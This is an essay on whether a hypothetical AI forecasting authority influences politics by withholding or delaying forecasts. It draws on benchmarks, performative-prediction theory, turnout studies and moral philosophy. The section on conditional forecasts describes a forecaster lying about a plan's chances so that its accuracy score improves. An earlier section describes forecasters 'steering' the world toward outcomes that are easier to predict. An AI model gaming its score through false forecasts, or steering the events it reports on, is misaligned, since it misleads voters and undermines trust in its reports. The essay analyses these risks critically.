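# Withholding or delaying forecasts as a political act by an AI authority

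## What an AI authority is and how its forecasts can change events

An AI authority is an artificial intelligence system that holds a recognised public office and whose forecasts most people believe to be better than anyone else's. No such system exists. The closest equivalents are human institutions such as central banks and budget offices, which publish projections of inflation, growth and public debt. An AI authority would also give probabilities for election results, bank failures and the effects of bills before a parliament, and it could revise them daily.

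An office like that has a reason not to publish some of its forecasts. If it announced that the government would probably lose, the news might demoralise the government's supporters or rouse them, and either way somebody would accuse the authority of meddling. It could withhold the forecast or delay publishing it until the votes are in. Whether either course keeps the authority out of politics depends partly on how much a published forecast changes events, and partly on what people conclude when an expected forecast does not appear.

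### How good AI forecasting is in 2026

The usual benchmark for forecasting skill is the superforecaster, a person whose record in forecasting tournaments is among the best. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from those that would not about as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

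In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several AI systems had likely caught up. ForecastBench is the institute's own ongoing test. Half of its questions are generated from data series such as economic statistics and share prices, and half are taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute could not reject the hypothesis that the leading system, from a company called Cassi AI, and the superforecasters were equally accurate (p = 0.41). It also could not reject equal accuracy for entries from xAI (p = 0.16 and 0.15) and Google DeepMind (p = 0.14). Failing to detect a gap is weaker evidence than detecting a lead, and the institute acknowledges that its results fit parity better than outperformance. It also last collected human forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies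 on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time.

Good Judgment, which sells the services of human superforecasters, objected to that stale baseline. It also pointed to one model whose predictions correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis that reports this reply, examines the second point. On market questions, ForecastBench gives entrants the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than that price, and none demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on an index where answering "50%" every time scores 50. Copying the price would have scored 70.93.

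For an AI authority, the point about prices matters more than the one about the stale baseline. If its forecasts mostly restate a number that anyone can look up, withholding them keeps no information from anyone. Withholding is a problem only when the forecasts contain information that polls and market prices lack.

Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) reports a comparison by Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, between a team of the ten best bots and ten professional forecasters. Both groups answered 99 questions about events in the first months of 2026, and Metaculus hid the human forecasts from the bots. The bots' average score was −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), where zero means level with the professionals. In the second quarter of 2025 it was −20.03. The paper's title is a fair summary, although nine of the ten professionals individually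 beat every bot. In the next round, described in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the bots scored −0.26, and only four professionals beat every bot.

A machine also won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, on September 5th. The Hindustan Times notes that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best and that the contest's forecasts reach only four months ahead. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting firm Preseen, likens such wins to exhibition matches.

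So the evidence supports little more than the claim that AI is level with the best people on short-range questions. AI may not get much better than that. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), predict that AI will never meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, because most of the remaining error is chance. However, an AI authority is defined by what people believe about its forecasts, and people could trust them more than their accuracy justifies. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* predicts that the public will accept "an 11% chance" from a machine when the same figure from a human pundit would sound bogus. Its outlook on whether anyone will act on such a forecast is pessimistic, since people already ignore the AI systems on their phones.

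Policy forecasts are usually conditional, such as a forecast of what will happen to the deficit if a bill passes. AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them, about a year before Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) appeared. Experts consulted for the essay thought AI systems still trailed top superforecasters on conditional questions. Causal questions are even harder, because if the bill passes, nobody observes what would have happened had it failed. An AI authority would face a causal question if it wanted to know how its own announcement would affect a bank.

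### Forecasts that change what they predict

A performative forecast is one whose publication changes the probability of the event it describes. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two everyday examples. In the first, a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, and the forecast defeats itself because drivers switch to that road and fill it up. In the second, a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip and displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely and so helps the forecast fulfil itself. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives a more harmful example of a self-fulfilling forecast, in which a model predicts a fall in the stock market, people who trust the model sell, and the market falls.

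Oskar Morgenstern, the economist who later helped to found game theory, argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published "with authority and reach", in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's paraphrase, would set off activity that changed the outcome it was meant to predict. An ordinary forecaster lacks that authority and reach. Suppose that savers follow ten forecasters, trust them equally and average their estimates. If one forecaster raises its estimate of the probability that a bank will fail by ten percentage points, the average rises by one point. If savers trust a single forecaster, their estimate rises by the full ten. Rival forecasters would reduce this effect only as long as they made their estimates independently, and many would presumably copy a source they believed to be better than themselves.

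Dominance also gives a forecaster another way to be right. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which is predicting the world as it stands, from steering, which is pushing the world towards a state that is easier to predict. A forecaster that everybody heeds can improve its record by steering, perhaps without anyone intending it, while one that nobody heeds can only learn. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes zero-sum competition between predictors, so that a forecaster gains nothing from an outcome that its rival can predict just as easily. That would remove the motive to steer, but the published forecast would still affect what savers do.

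Morgenstern concluded that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of theory and statistics alone. Two papers from 1954 showed that reactions to a forecast need not falsify it. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, distinguished private predictions, which do not affect events, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction could still come true. Herbert Simon asked the same question about elections, where voters may flock to the predicted winner or rally to the predicted loser. Let R(q) be the probability of the event once a forecast of q is public. If small changes in q never make R(q) jump, its graph is an unbroken curve across a square with sides from 0 to 1, so it must meet the diagonal, where R(q) = q. A forecast at that point is self-consistent, meaning that it is still correct after people have reacted to it. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the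 Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, strengthened the result by showing that an algorithm can efficiently find accurate forecasts from data, even when reactions do jump. He also showed that such forecasts may be undesirable, because a forecaster can match outcomes perfectly on average yet explain none of their variation and have a larger error than any alternative would have produced.

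Continuity guarantees at least one self-consistent forecast, but there may be more than one. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks how likely her company is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer. A forecast of 10% would drive investors away and so prove correct, while a forecast of 90% would attract them and also prove correct. A forecaster that considers only accuracy has no basis for choosing between the two, yet its choice affects the company's chance of success.

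### An election, a weak bank and a tax plan

Imagine a country with an AI authority and an election six weeks away. The authority holds three forecasts.

- The polls give the government a 50% chance of winning. The authority gives it 30%.
- One of the country's banks is weak. If the authority publishes nothing about it, the bank fails with probability 10%. If the authority publishes a failure probability of q, depositors react, and the bank fails with probability 0.05 + 0.9q.
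- The government has promised a tax plan which, it says, will add 0.5% of GDP to the deficit. The authority's forecast is 2%.

The three forecasts are performative in different ways. Publishing the 30% forecast may shift votes, turnout or donations, but only evidence from real elections and experiments can suggest in which direction and by how much. The tax forecast hardly affects what the plan would cost if it became law, but it can affect whether the plan becomes law, since voters learn from it that the government is out by 1.5% of GDP. Delay matters more here than permanent silence, because a correct figure released in week seven comes too late for voters. Only the bank case is simple enough to work through exactly.

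Suppose the authority privately forecasts a 10% chance that the bank will fail, and this is correct as long as the forecast stays private. If the authority publishes it, some depositors who had not been thinking about the bank withdraw their money. The probability of failure rises to 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.14, so the published forecast is too low.

The authority could correct itself and publish 14%, but that would make failure 17.6% likely. Publishing 17.6% would make it 20.8% likely, and each further revision would close a tenth of the remaining distance to 50%. A published forecast q is accurate only if q = 0.05 + 0.9q, and the only solution is q = 0.5. The authority can therefore be right only if it publishes 50%, which multiplies the danger by five.

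The table also shows the expected Brier score, a standard measure of a forecast's error. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with failure counted as 1 and survival as 0.

| Published forecast | Probability of failure afterwards | Gap between the two | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5 points | 0.050 |
| 5.6% | 10% | 4.4 points | 0.092 |
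| 10% | 14% | 4 points | 0.122 |
| 50% | 50% | none | 0.250 |
| 100% | 95% | 5 points | 0.050 |

The authority has to publish about 5.6%, which it knows is too low, to leave the bank as safe as publishing nothing would. It has to publish an even lower figure to make the bank safer. Publishing a correct figure would therefore leave the bank less safe than publishing nothing.

The last column illustrates Perdomo's warning, because the self-consistent forecast has the worst expected score of any number the authority could publish. A system rewarded only on its Brier score would announce either that the bank is certain to survive or that it is certain to fail, which would score equally well. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) calls a self-consistent forecast a "fixed point", meaning that it equals what the forecaster believes after making it, and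 calls the forecast with the best expected score "performatively optimal".

Much of this result depends on the numbers chosen. The 0.9 describes very jumpy depositors and is an assumption, not a figure taken from a real bank run. Had the reaction been 0.05 + 0.5q, a published forecast of 10% would have left the risk at exactly 10%, and the authority could have been both accurate and harmless. The conflict does not arise with every forecast, but appears when the self-consistent forecast is well above the risk that silence would leave. This is most plausible where fear feeds on itself, as it does with deposits.

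A vague forecast can also make the bank more likely to fail. Heitzig proposes that a forecaster publish a range set in advance by a rule. Under his conditions, the range runs from the probability that holds when the forecaster gives no answer to the self-consistent value that repeated revision would reach. For this bank, the range is "between 10% and 50%". The rule removes the authority's discretion over the number, as Heitzig intends. But if depositors respond to the range as they would to some figure inside it, the bank still fails with a probability of at least 14%.

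The remaining option is to publish nothing, which the example assumes will keep the risk at 10%. Heitzig makes a similar assumption when he treats a refusal to answer as a baseline that carries no information. But if depositors know that the authority has a forecast for every large bank and can't find the one for theirs, they may infer something from its absence.

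## What happens when forecasts of elections and crises are published

The case for withholding depends on evidence that published forecasts change what people do. Most of that evidence is about election turnout. In a standard political science model, a person votes if P × B + D > C, where P is the probability that her vote decides the election, B is what she gains if her side wins, D is her sense of civic duty and C is the time, effort and expense of voting. A forecast affects her estimate of P, because her vote seems less likely to matter once the result looks settled.

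### How voters react to a probability of winning

Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, showed 4,151 Americans a projection for an invented Senate race. Participants saw their preferred candidate's expected share of the vote, the equivalent probability of winning, or both. Small leads in vote share translate into large probabilities of winning, so a candidate with an expected 55% of the vote had an 87% chance of winning. Participants who saw the 55% figure expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote on average, while those who saw the 87% figure expected 64.6%, which would be a landslide. People who saw probabilities were also about 7% more certain who would win.

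To test whether such impressions affect voting, the researchers had 1,171 people play a game. Players started with $15. In each of five rounds, they joined one of two teams, saw a forecast set at random and decided whether to pay $1 to vote. They had read that voting would improve their team's chances. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. A forecast 20 points away from even odds reduced voting by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and one 40 points away reduced it by 6.9. Changes in the projected vote share had no detectable effect.

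In the worked case, the AI authority's forecast of 30% for the government is 20 points from even odds. If real voters behaved like the players, publishing it would reduce turnout by 3.4 points. An equal fall on both sides of an evenly divided electorate would not change the result, and Westwood and colleagues found no sign that players reacted differently when their team was ahead than when it was behind. But if turnout would otherwise be 60% on each side and only one side lost 3.4 points, the other side would win by 2.9% of the vote, enough to decide a close election.

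The statistician Andrew Gelman (2020) reviewed the public argument that the study provoked in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*. Nate Silver, founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, thought the paper should not have been published, because its participants were underconfident when they saw probabilities. The data give him some support, since participants shown an 87% chance put it at only 69.9% on average. However, the same participants expected a landslide, and voters who expect a landslide may stay at home whatever probability they give the result.

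Oleg Urminsky, who had studied the same two formats with Lucy Shen, agreed that probabilities lead to more extreme beliefs but found no significant effect on people's intention to vote (854 participants across four studies, p = 0.13). Westwood's team had not found a clear effect on intentions either. They replied that 93% of their survey participants said they would vote, which leaves little room for a forecast to make a difference, and that the game was a better test because voting in it cost money. Gelman considered Urminsky and Shen's estimate too noisy to settle the question, and said he didn't know whether probabilistic forecasts can swing an election.

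### French voters who already knew the result

France's overseas territories provide evidence from real elections. Before 2005, people in the Caribbean territories, French Guiana and French Polynesia voted on the same Sunday as the mainland, but several hours later. The mainland has about 96% of the French population, and its television channels announce very accurate estimates of the result at 8 p.m. Paris time. That is early afternoon in the Caribbean and morning in Polynesia, so many people there could learn who had won before they voted. In 2005, a reform moved voting in these territories to Saturday.

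In *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting*, Morton, Muller and colleagues (2015) compared France's western territories with its eastern ones, such as New Caledonia, which had always voted before the mainland result was known. Between the presidential elections of 2002 and 2007, turnout rose from 46% to 65% in the west and from 55% to 64% in the east, so the west gained about 10 points more. In their main regressions, they estimated that knowing the result lowered turnout by about 11 points, and estimates from other specifications ranged from 6 to 18. As a check, they ran the same comparison on parliamentary elections, where the mainland result does not determine who will represent a territory, and found no significant effect.

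Only five territories changed their voting day, so a local shock in a few of them could distort the estimate. A more serious limit is that voters knew the result of an election that was, in nearly every case, already over, rather than a forecast of it. The eleven-point effect is therefore closer to an upper limit on a forecast's effect than to a prediction of the effect of the AI authority's 30% forecast. If the trend in the game continued to complete certainty, 50 points from even odds, voting would fall by about 8.5 points. This is similar to the eleven-point effect, but the similarity may be a coincidence.

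A smaller effect appeared in mainland France in 2017, when Belgian and Swiss media published exit polls before polling stations closed. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* estimates that turnout fell by 3 to 4 points after the leak. The study compares turnout at different times of day with turnout in the first round and in earlier elections, so it has no control group of voters whom the leak could not reach.

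### Which side a forecast helps

Lower turnout matters less to a politically neutral authority than turnout that falls more on one side. In *Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2023) studied turnout in Switzerland, where a national poll usually comes out 11 days before a referendum and the canton of Geneva counts postal votes every day. Across 52 referendums, a poll that was closer by one standard deviation raised turnout by 0.4 percentage points on each of the next three days. Turnout rose the day after the poll, but political advertising increased only on the third day, so the campaigns cannot have caused the initial rise.

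The additional voters seem to have come mainly from the side that was behind. Bursztyn and colleagues infer this from places where the parties that backed the trailing side are strong, since they do not observe how individuals voted. In their simulations, plausible changes in the polls would have reversed the results of several referendums, including ones on immigration, pensions and corporate tax.

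Field experiments have mostly found that telling people a race is close has little or no effect on turnout. During the 2010 US elections for state governor, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues showed some people polls indicating a close race and others polls that did not (*One in a Million*, 2020). The polls changed participants' beliefs about how close the race was, but not their turnout. A much larger experiment in 2014 also found little relationship between the two. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest a possible explanation: everyone in such an experiment can see other polls before election day, so the two groups may end up with the same beliefs.

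An AI authority's forecast would resemble a Swiss national poll more than a message from a researcher, because it would reach the whole electorate at once and newspapers would repeat it. The Swiss study is therefore the better guide to whether the forecast would have an effect. It is a weaker guide to the size of that effect, because it measures responses to polls about referendums rather than to probabilities about parties.

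The direction of the effect is harder to predict. In the Swiss data, a lopsided poll discourages the side that is behind, so a 30% forecast would hurt the government. The French study points the same way, because voters in the western territories tended to vote for the mainland winner when they knew who it was and stopped doing so after the reform. That estimate relies on only two presidential elections after the reform, and with conventional standard errors it is significant only at the 10% level. But Westwood and colleagues suspect that forecasts in 2016 made Hillary Clinton's supporters complacent, and the same effect on the leading side would help a government that is behind. An authority that wanted to offset its own influence would therefore not know which side to favor.

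### Laws against late polls, and a forecaster's doubts

Many legislatures consider the risk serious enough to justify restricting speech. A 2002 survey of 66 countries found that 30 banned the publication of opinion polls before an election, for periods ranging from one day to a month. Of the 59 countries that allowed exit polls, 41 prohibited their publication until voting had ended, according to Morton and colleagues. In Germany, the fine for publishing them early can reach €50,000. France introduced a one-week ban on publishing polls in 1977 and shortened it in 2002 to election day and the day before. The French government argued that its western territories should vote on Saturday because knowing the mainland result could increase abstention and influence how people voted.

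These laws are evidence that legislators fear the effects of polls, but not that polls have those effects. They are also a limited model for the AI authority, because a two-day ban would not cover a forecast that is ready six weeks before the vote. Their advantage is that they apply to every forecast, whichever party is ahead. Some countries have rules with the opposite aim, which require official budget forecasts before an election.

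A private forecaster can set his own rule for when to publish. In 2013 Silver told an audience in St. Louis that polls can affect elections and that if his forecasts began to have too much influence in 2014 or 2016, "maybe I'll stop doing it", according to PoliticusUSA, a partisan news site. He hoped to make people better informed without changing how they behaved. He kept forecasting, and by 2020 he was attacking the best-known study that claimed to find the influence he had worried about. In 2013 he had considered giving up election forecasts altogether, which is a different policy from withholding one forecast after seeing its result.

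People other than voters also act on election forecasts. James Comey, the FBI director in 2016, later said he had been certain Clinton would win when he told Congress, shortly before the election, that he was reopening the investigation into her emails. Westwood and colleagues cite this as a case in which the apparent state of the race shaped an official's decision. It is one man's account, but it describes a way forecasts could affect politics that studies of turnout would miss.

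### A bank run and an earthquake advisory

Forecasts can move markets within minutes. On election night in 2018, an error in how FiveThirtyEight's live model handled partial counts briefly put the Republicans' chance of keeping the House of Representatives at 60%. According to Westwood and colleagues, the odds on PredictIt, a betting market, rose above 50%, and yields on American government bonds jumped by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. The Republicans had no real advantage to explain the jump, although some traders may have misread the same counts themselves.

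Banks are more exposed than bond markets because their customers can cause the failure they fear. On the evening of September 13th 2007 the BBC reported that Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. The next morning savers queued outside its branches, although regulators insisted that the bank was solvent. The queues ended only after the government promised on September 17th to guarantee deposits. The savers had reason to worry, since deposit insurance then covered only the first £2,000 in full and 90% of the next £33,000.

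The report that the Bank of England was supporting Northern Rock was true. Savers who had not been thinking about Northern Rock learned from it that the bank was in trouble, even though a central bank's support might have been expected to reassure them. Mervyn King, then the Bank of England's governor, told members of parliament a week later that he would have preferred to lend covertly but believed European rules on market disclosure prevented it. This is probably the best real example of an official who wanted to withhold information because publishing it would itself cause harm.

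The run on Northern Rock supports the assumption behind the worked case, in which depositors' reactions push the only self-consistent forecast up to 50%. It does not show that secrecy would have saved the bank. Northern Rock relied for most of its funding on money markets, which had dried up in August, before most savers noticed anything. The authorities were also preparing to announce the support themselves. The run also differs from the worked case because the BBC reported something that had already happened, whereas the AI authority would be publishing a probability.

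On August 8th 2024 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck off the Japanese island of Kyushu, and the Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first advisory about a possible great earthquake along the Nankai Trough, a fault zone off the Pacific coast. Officials put the probability of such an earthquake within a week at roughly 0.5%, compared with about 0.1% in an ordinary week. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida cancelled a trip to Central Asia. Some resorts closed their beaches in the middle of the holiday season, travellers cancelled hotel bookings, trains ran more slowly along part of the coast, and shoppers stocked up on water and rice. The government lifted its call for special vigilance after a week in which no great earthquake occurred.

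Officials defended the advisory as a request to check supplies and evacuation routes while carrying on with normal life. They stressed that it was not a prediction of an earthquake. They could also point to March 2011, when a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck two days before Japan's tsunami disaster.

A rough calculation shows why a forecast of 0.5% can be worth publishing. The Japanese government estimates that a Nankai earthquake could kill around 300,000 people in the worst case. A 0.5% chance of that is 1,500 expected deaths. If a week of extra preparation prevented one in ten of those deaths, the advisory would save 150 lives on average, even though it would look like a false alarm 199 times out of 200. The one in ten is an assumption, and an average earthquake would kill fewer people than the worst case, but the benefit remains large under more cautious assumptions.

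Publishing an earthquake forecast cannot cause an earthquake. Reactions to the forecast can only change how much damage the earthquake does, and most of them reduce it. But people who react to a forecast that a bank will fail can cause the failure, so the argument for withholding forecasts is much stronger for banks than for natural disasters. Elections resemble banks in this respect because the people who read the forecast also decide the result.

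### Forecasts of what each plan would do

An authority could avoid some of this feedback by publishing only conditional forecasts ("if plan A, then X"), as climate scientists do when they project global temperatures under different levels of emissions. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) explains the idea with a simplified example from the Covid pandemic.

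Suppose a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections is above 50%, and that distancing always works. If the forecaster announces a probability above 50%, the government acts and there are few infections. If the forecaster announces 50% or less, the government does nothing and many infections are certain. No announced probability can match the probability that results from announcing it, because the government's response changes abruptly at 50%.

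Now suppose the forecaster instead publishes two forecasts, one of many infections without distancing and one of few infections with it. The government reads both and chooses distancing, there are few infections, and the forecast for distancing is right. This works because the forecasts affect infections only through the government's decision. If frightened people also chose to stay at home after reading them, the forecasts would affect infections by a second route, and conditioning on the government's decision would no longer remove the feedback.

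The 2% forecast for the tax plan in the worked case is already conditional, and publishing it would not make it wrong. It can still determine whether the plan goes ahead, as the Covid forecast determined whether the government imposed distancing. Pandemic forecasts are meant to influence policy in this way, but publishing the tax forecast six weeks before an election means contradicting the government in front of the voters.

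An AI authority that withholds an election forecast may also have to withhold economic forecasts, because an unconditional forecast of the deficit has to include a prediction of what policymakers will do. *Optimal Information Acquisition Under Intervention* (Nieto-Barthaburu, 2026) gives the example of an economist forecasting American inflation, who must also predict how the Federal Reserve will respond. The AI authority would have to predict who wins the election. Suppose that the tax plan passes if the government wins and fails if it loses. With a 30% chance of victory, the plan's expected effect on the deficit is 0.3 × 2%, or 0.6% of GDP. Anyone who saw both the 0.6% and the conditional figure of 2% could divide the first by the second and recover the 30% that the authority meant to keep private.

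Conditional forecasts are also hard to check, because nobody can score the forecast for a rejected plan. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules, which reward accuracy when a forecast does not influence the outcome, cannot in general guarantee honest forecasts when it does.

A forecaster scored on accuracy can be tempted to lie. Suppose plan A has a 10% chance of producing strong growth and plan B has a 50% chance, and voters will choose whichever has the better forecast. If the forecaster reports these chances honestly, plan B wins and the forecaster's expected Brier score (lower is better) is 0.25. If it instead claims that plan B has no chance, plan A wins and the forecaster's expected score improves to 0.09. The lie goes undetected because nobody tries plan B.

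Boeken and colleagues propose, as one remedy, tying the forecaster's reward to how well things turn out for the decision-maker. That may suit a company with a single owner, but voters in an election disagree about what counts as a good outcome, so someone would have to make a political choice about whose goals the authority's reward reflects.

None of this evidence compares publishing a forecast with withholding one that people know exists. When the French territories began voting on Saturday, no exit poll existed yet, so none was being withheld. Northern Rock's savers had not been waiting for an announcement that never came. The evidence supports the claim that publication can change elections and crises, though by uncertain amounts. It does not show that an authority avoids affecting events when it withholds a forecast that everybody knows it has.

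## Whether withholding a forecast is a way of influencing politics

Evidence that published forecasts affect votes does not show whether withheld forecasts do too. The question is difficult partly because "staying silent" covers several different acts. In the worked case, the government says its tax plan will add 0.5% of GDP to the deficit, while the AI authority expects 2%. The authority could leave voters without a clear and timely figure of its own in six ways.

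| Act | Example with the tax plan | Must a forecast exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Not making a forecast | The authority never works out what the plan would cost | No |
| Withholding | It works out 2% and tells nobody | Yes |
| Delaying | It has the 2% now and publishes it in week seven, after the vote | Yes |
| Publishing vaguely | It has the 2% and announces that the plan "may cost more than stated" | Yes |
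| Refusing a direct question | A journalist asks for the cost and the authority declines to answer | No |
| Telling only some people | It gives the 2% to the finance minister | Yes |

A journalist who hears "no comment" can't tell whether the authority has a forecast or never made one. With a human budget office, the difference may be visible because estimating the cost of a tax plan takes staff time. An AI system might do it in minutes, so "we have no forecast" could just mean that nobody has asked the system for one. A forecast can also exist as part of another forecast. For example, an unconditional forecast of the deficit includes an estimate of who will win the election.

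Instead of delaying a finished forecast, the authority could wait until week seven to start work on the plan. Voters would receive the same figure on the same day. But only an authority that already has the 2% figure can be keeping quiet because of what it found, so suspicions of bias fall mainly on withholding or delaying a forecast that already exists.

### The argument for silence

An official who wanted to defend withholding might argue as follows.

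1. Publishing a forecast changes political outcomes.
2. Withholding it leaves outcomes as they would otherwise be.
3. An authority answers only for changes that it makes.
4. So withholding a forecast is not political influence.

The conclusion depends on premises 2 and 3. Premise 1 explains why an authority might withhold forecasts, since it would have no reason to hide forecasts that changed nothing. Studies of turnout and the run on Northern Rock support premise 1, although the size of the effect is uncertain.

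The argument also depends on "political influence" meaning influence that the authority has to answer for. In a looser sense, anything that affects an election is political influence. If publishing the 2% would lose the government votes, then withholding it leaves the government with more votes than publishing would. Anyone who defends withholding has to explain why it shouldn't be compared with publishing.

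### What outcomes would otherwise be

One possible comparison is with a world without the authority. In that world, someone else would probably have costed the tax plan, perhaps a human budget office that the authority replaced. If that office would have published 1.5%, voters who hear only the government's 0.5% are worse informed than they would have been, and premise 2 is false.

But the comparison with a world without the authority is doubtful. Philosophers have tried the same kind of comparison to decide whether a person did harm or merely allowed it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives a counterexample from Shelly Kagan. A prince squanders his inheritance and begs his elder brother, the new king, for food. The king refuses and the prince starves. Had the king never existed, the prince would have inherited the throne and survived, yet the king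 clearly let his brother die and did not kill him. The comparison measures the effect of the king's existence rather than the effect of his refusal. Likewise, comparing with a world without the authority measures the effect of setting up the office, which is different from the effect of keeping quiet about one tax plan.

A defender of silence will prefer to compare withholding with a world in which the authority exists but never forecasts. Voters there hear the government's 0.5% and nothing from the authority, just as they do when it withholds the 2%, so Premise 2 is true or nearly true. The philosopher Alan Donagan proposed a similar test for individuals, based on what would have happened if the person had not intervened, for instance because they were asleep. For an AI authority, the equivalent might be switching it off until the election is over.

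This test gives an odd result if a computer automatically releases each new costing at noon unless the authority blocks it. If the authority were switched off, the 2% would still appear on schedule, so blocking it changes the outcome. Jonathan Bennett raised a similar difficulty with the case of Henry, whose hand will jerk up and set off an alarm unless he suppresses a spasm. Under Donagan's test, Henry keeps the alarm silent, although intuitively he just refrains from setting it off. The defender could likewise say that an authority that blocks a release just refrains from publishing. But whether an authority has influenced an election should hardly depend on its software's default setting.

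The comparison also changes if people expect the authority to speak. Suppose it has costed every party's tax plan at the last four elections. Newspapers and private economists may have stopped doing their own sums, so its silence would leave voters with less information than if nobody had relied on it, even if nobody draws conclusions from the missing figure. Measured against what people expected, premise 2 is false. The defender can reply that an expectation creates no entitlement, since otherwise journalists could oblige the authority to forecast anything by predicting that it would. This reply is fair when the expectation comes from outside, but much weaker when the authority created it through its own record.

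People's sense of the right baseline is also easy to shift. In an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, respondents chose between two treatment plans for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The safer plan was chosen by 72% of those who read that it would save 200 people, but by only 22% of those who read that 400 would die under it, which is the same result. A newspaper could likewise describe the authority as taking a forecast away from voters or as declining to give them one.

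The philosopher Frances Kamm argues that such framing does not affect how the distinction between doing and allowing should be used, because the correct baseline is normally what would happen if the agent did not intervene. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Colombo replies that this argument depends on already accepting a particular account of the distinction. The same circularity arises for the authority, since the dispute is about whether its silence counts as intervening. Facts about voters can't settle that dispute, though a rule about what the authority ought to publish might. However, premise 3 was supposed to make such a rule unnecessary.

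### Doing and allowing

Premise 3 resembles the familiar moral idea that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Most people, for example, think it worse to push someone's head under water than to fail to throw a drowning person a life preserver. Philosophers disagree about exactly how to distinguish doing harm from allowing it, and an authority's silence can count as either.

Philippa Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it by a person's role in the sequence of events that leads to the harm. Someone who starts the sequence, or keeps it going when it would have stopped, does harm. Someone who removes an obstacle to it, or fails to put one in its way, allows harm. In the worked case, the sequence starts with the government's figure of 0.5%, which voters believe. An authority that withholds the 2% fails to put an obstacle in the way, so it allows the mistake to continue. A vague statement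 could be worse. If newspapers were beginning to doubt the 0.5% and the authority announced that the figure was "within the normal range of uncertainty", it would be doing harm by Foot's standard, because it would revive a mistake that was dying out.

Foot also thought that a person can do harm by doing nothing. An actor who fails to turn up generally spoils the performance, rather than merely allowing it to be spoiled. Similarly, an authority whose costings have become a regular part of election campaigns may harm a campaign by withholding them, rather than merely allowing it to be harmed.

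Warren Quinn gave more weight to whether a person's most direct contribution is an action or an inaction, but he made an exception. Suppose a train passenger hurrying to rescue drowning people sees someone tied to the track and could stop the train. Quinn thinks the passenger kills that person if he lets the train run on because it is taking him where he wants to go. He does not think so if the passenger has some other reason for not stopping the train and would not have minded someone else stopping it.

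Quinn's exception suggests asking whether a silent authority would mind if voters learned the true cost from somebody else. It would mind if it wanted the government to win, but if it only wanted to keep its own name out of the campaign, it should be content for an independent economist to publish 2%, though it would presumably object to a leak of its own forecast.

On Fiona Woollard's account, the absence of a barrier is normally just a background condition for a harm, but it can become part of the harmful sequence if the barrier belonged to the victim. A private forecaster owns its figures, but taxpayers would presumably pay for the AI authority's. If the law also entitles the public to see them, an authority that withholds them is holding back something that belongs to the voters. *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, a review of her book, objects that her use of "normal presuppositions"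 leaves some clear cases of doing harm unexplained. This objection matters here because people may disagree about whether publishing forecasts is normal.

Two of Jeff McMahan's examples, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, show that whether withdrawing help kills people or allows them to die can depend on who owns the help. In one, a man learns that his accountant has misunderstood him and is about to give a tenth of his income to save the inhabitants of a poor village. He phones to stop the gift, and so allows them to die. In the other, a firefighter has placed a net under a man falling from a burning building, and the man's enemy kills him by pulling it away. Cancelling the release of a costing is like stopping the gift if the authority may do as it likes with its own work, and more like removing the net if it may not.

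None of these philosophers supports premise 3 as stated. They think that allowing harm is easier to justify than doing it, but that it still needs justification. People are held responsible for failing to water houseplants and, more seriously, for failing to feed children. Bennett thought that only someone confused would see "I could have prevented it, but I did not" as much like "I had nothing to do with it".

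A defender of withholding can rely on a weaker premise, that an authority needs stronger reasons to change an outcome than to let it stand. It then follows only that withholding a forecast is easier to justify than publishing it, other things being equal, and withholding may still be a form of influence.

Even this version requires publication to harm somebody. Publishing the 2% forecast might lose the government votes and win them for the opposition. The opposition's gain wouldn't excuse the harm to the government if, as Mogensen and MacAskill argue, doing good lacks the special moral significance of doing harm. *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh, 2025) reports that they use this argument to reject a similar defence in a debate about unforeseeable consequences.

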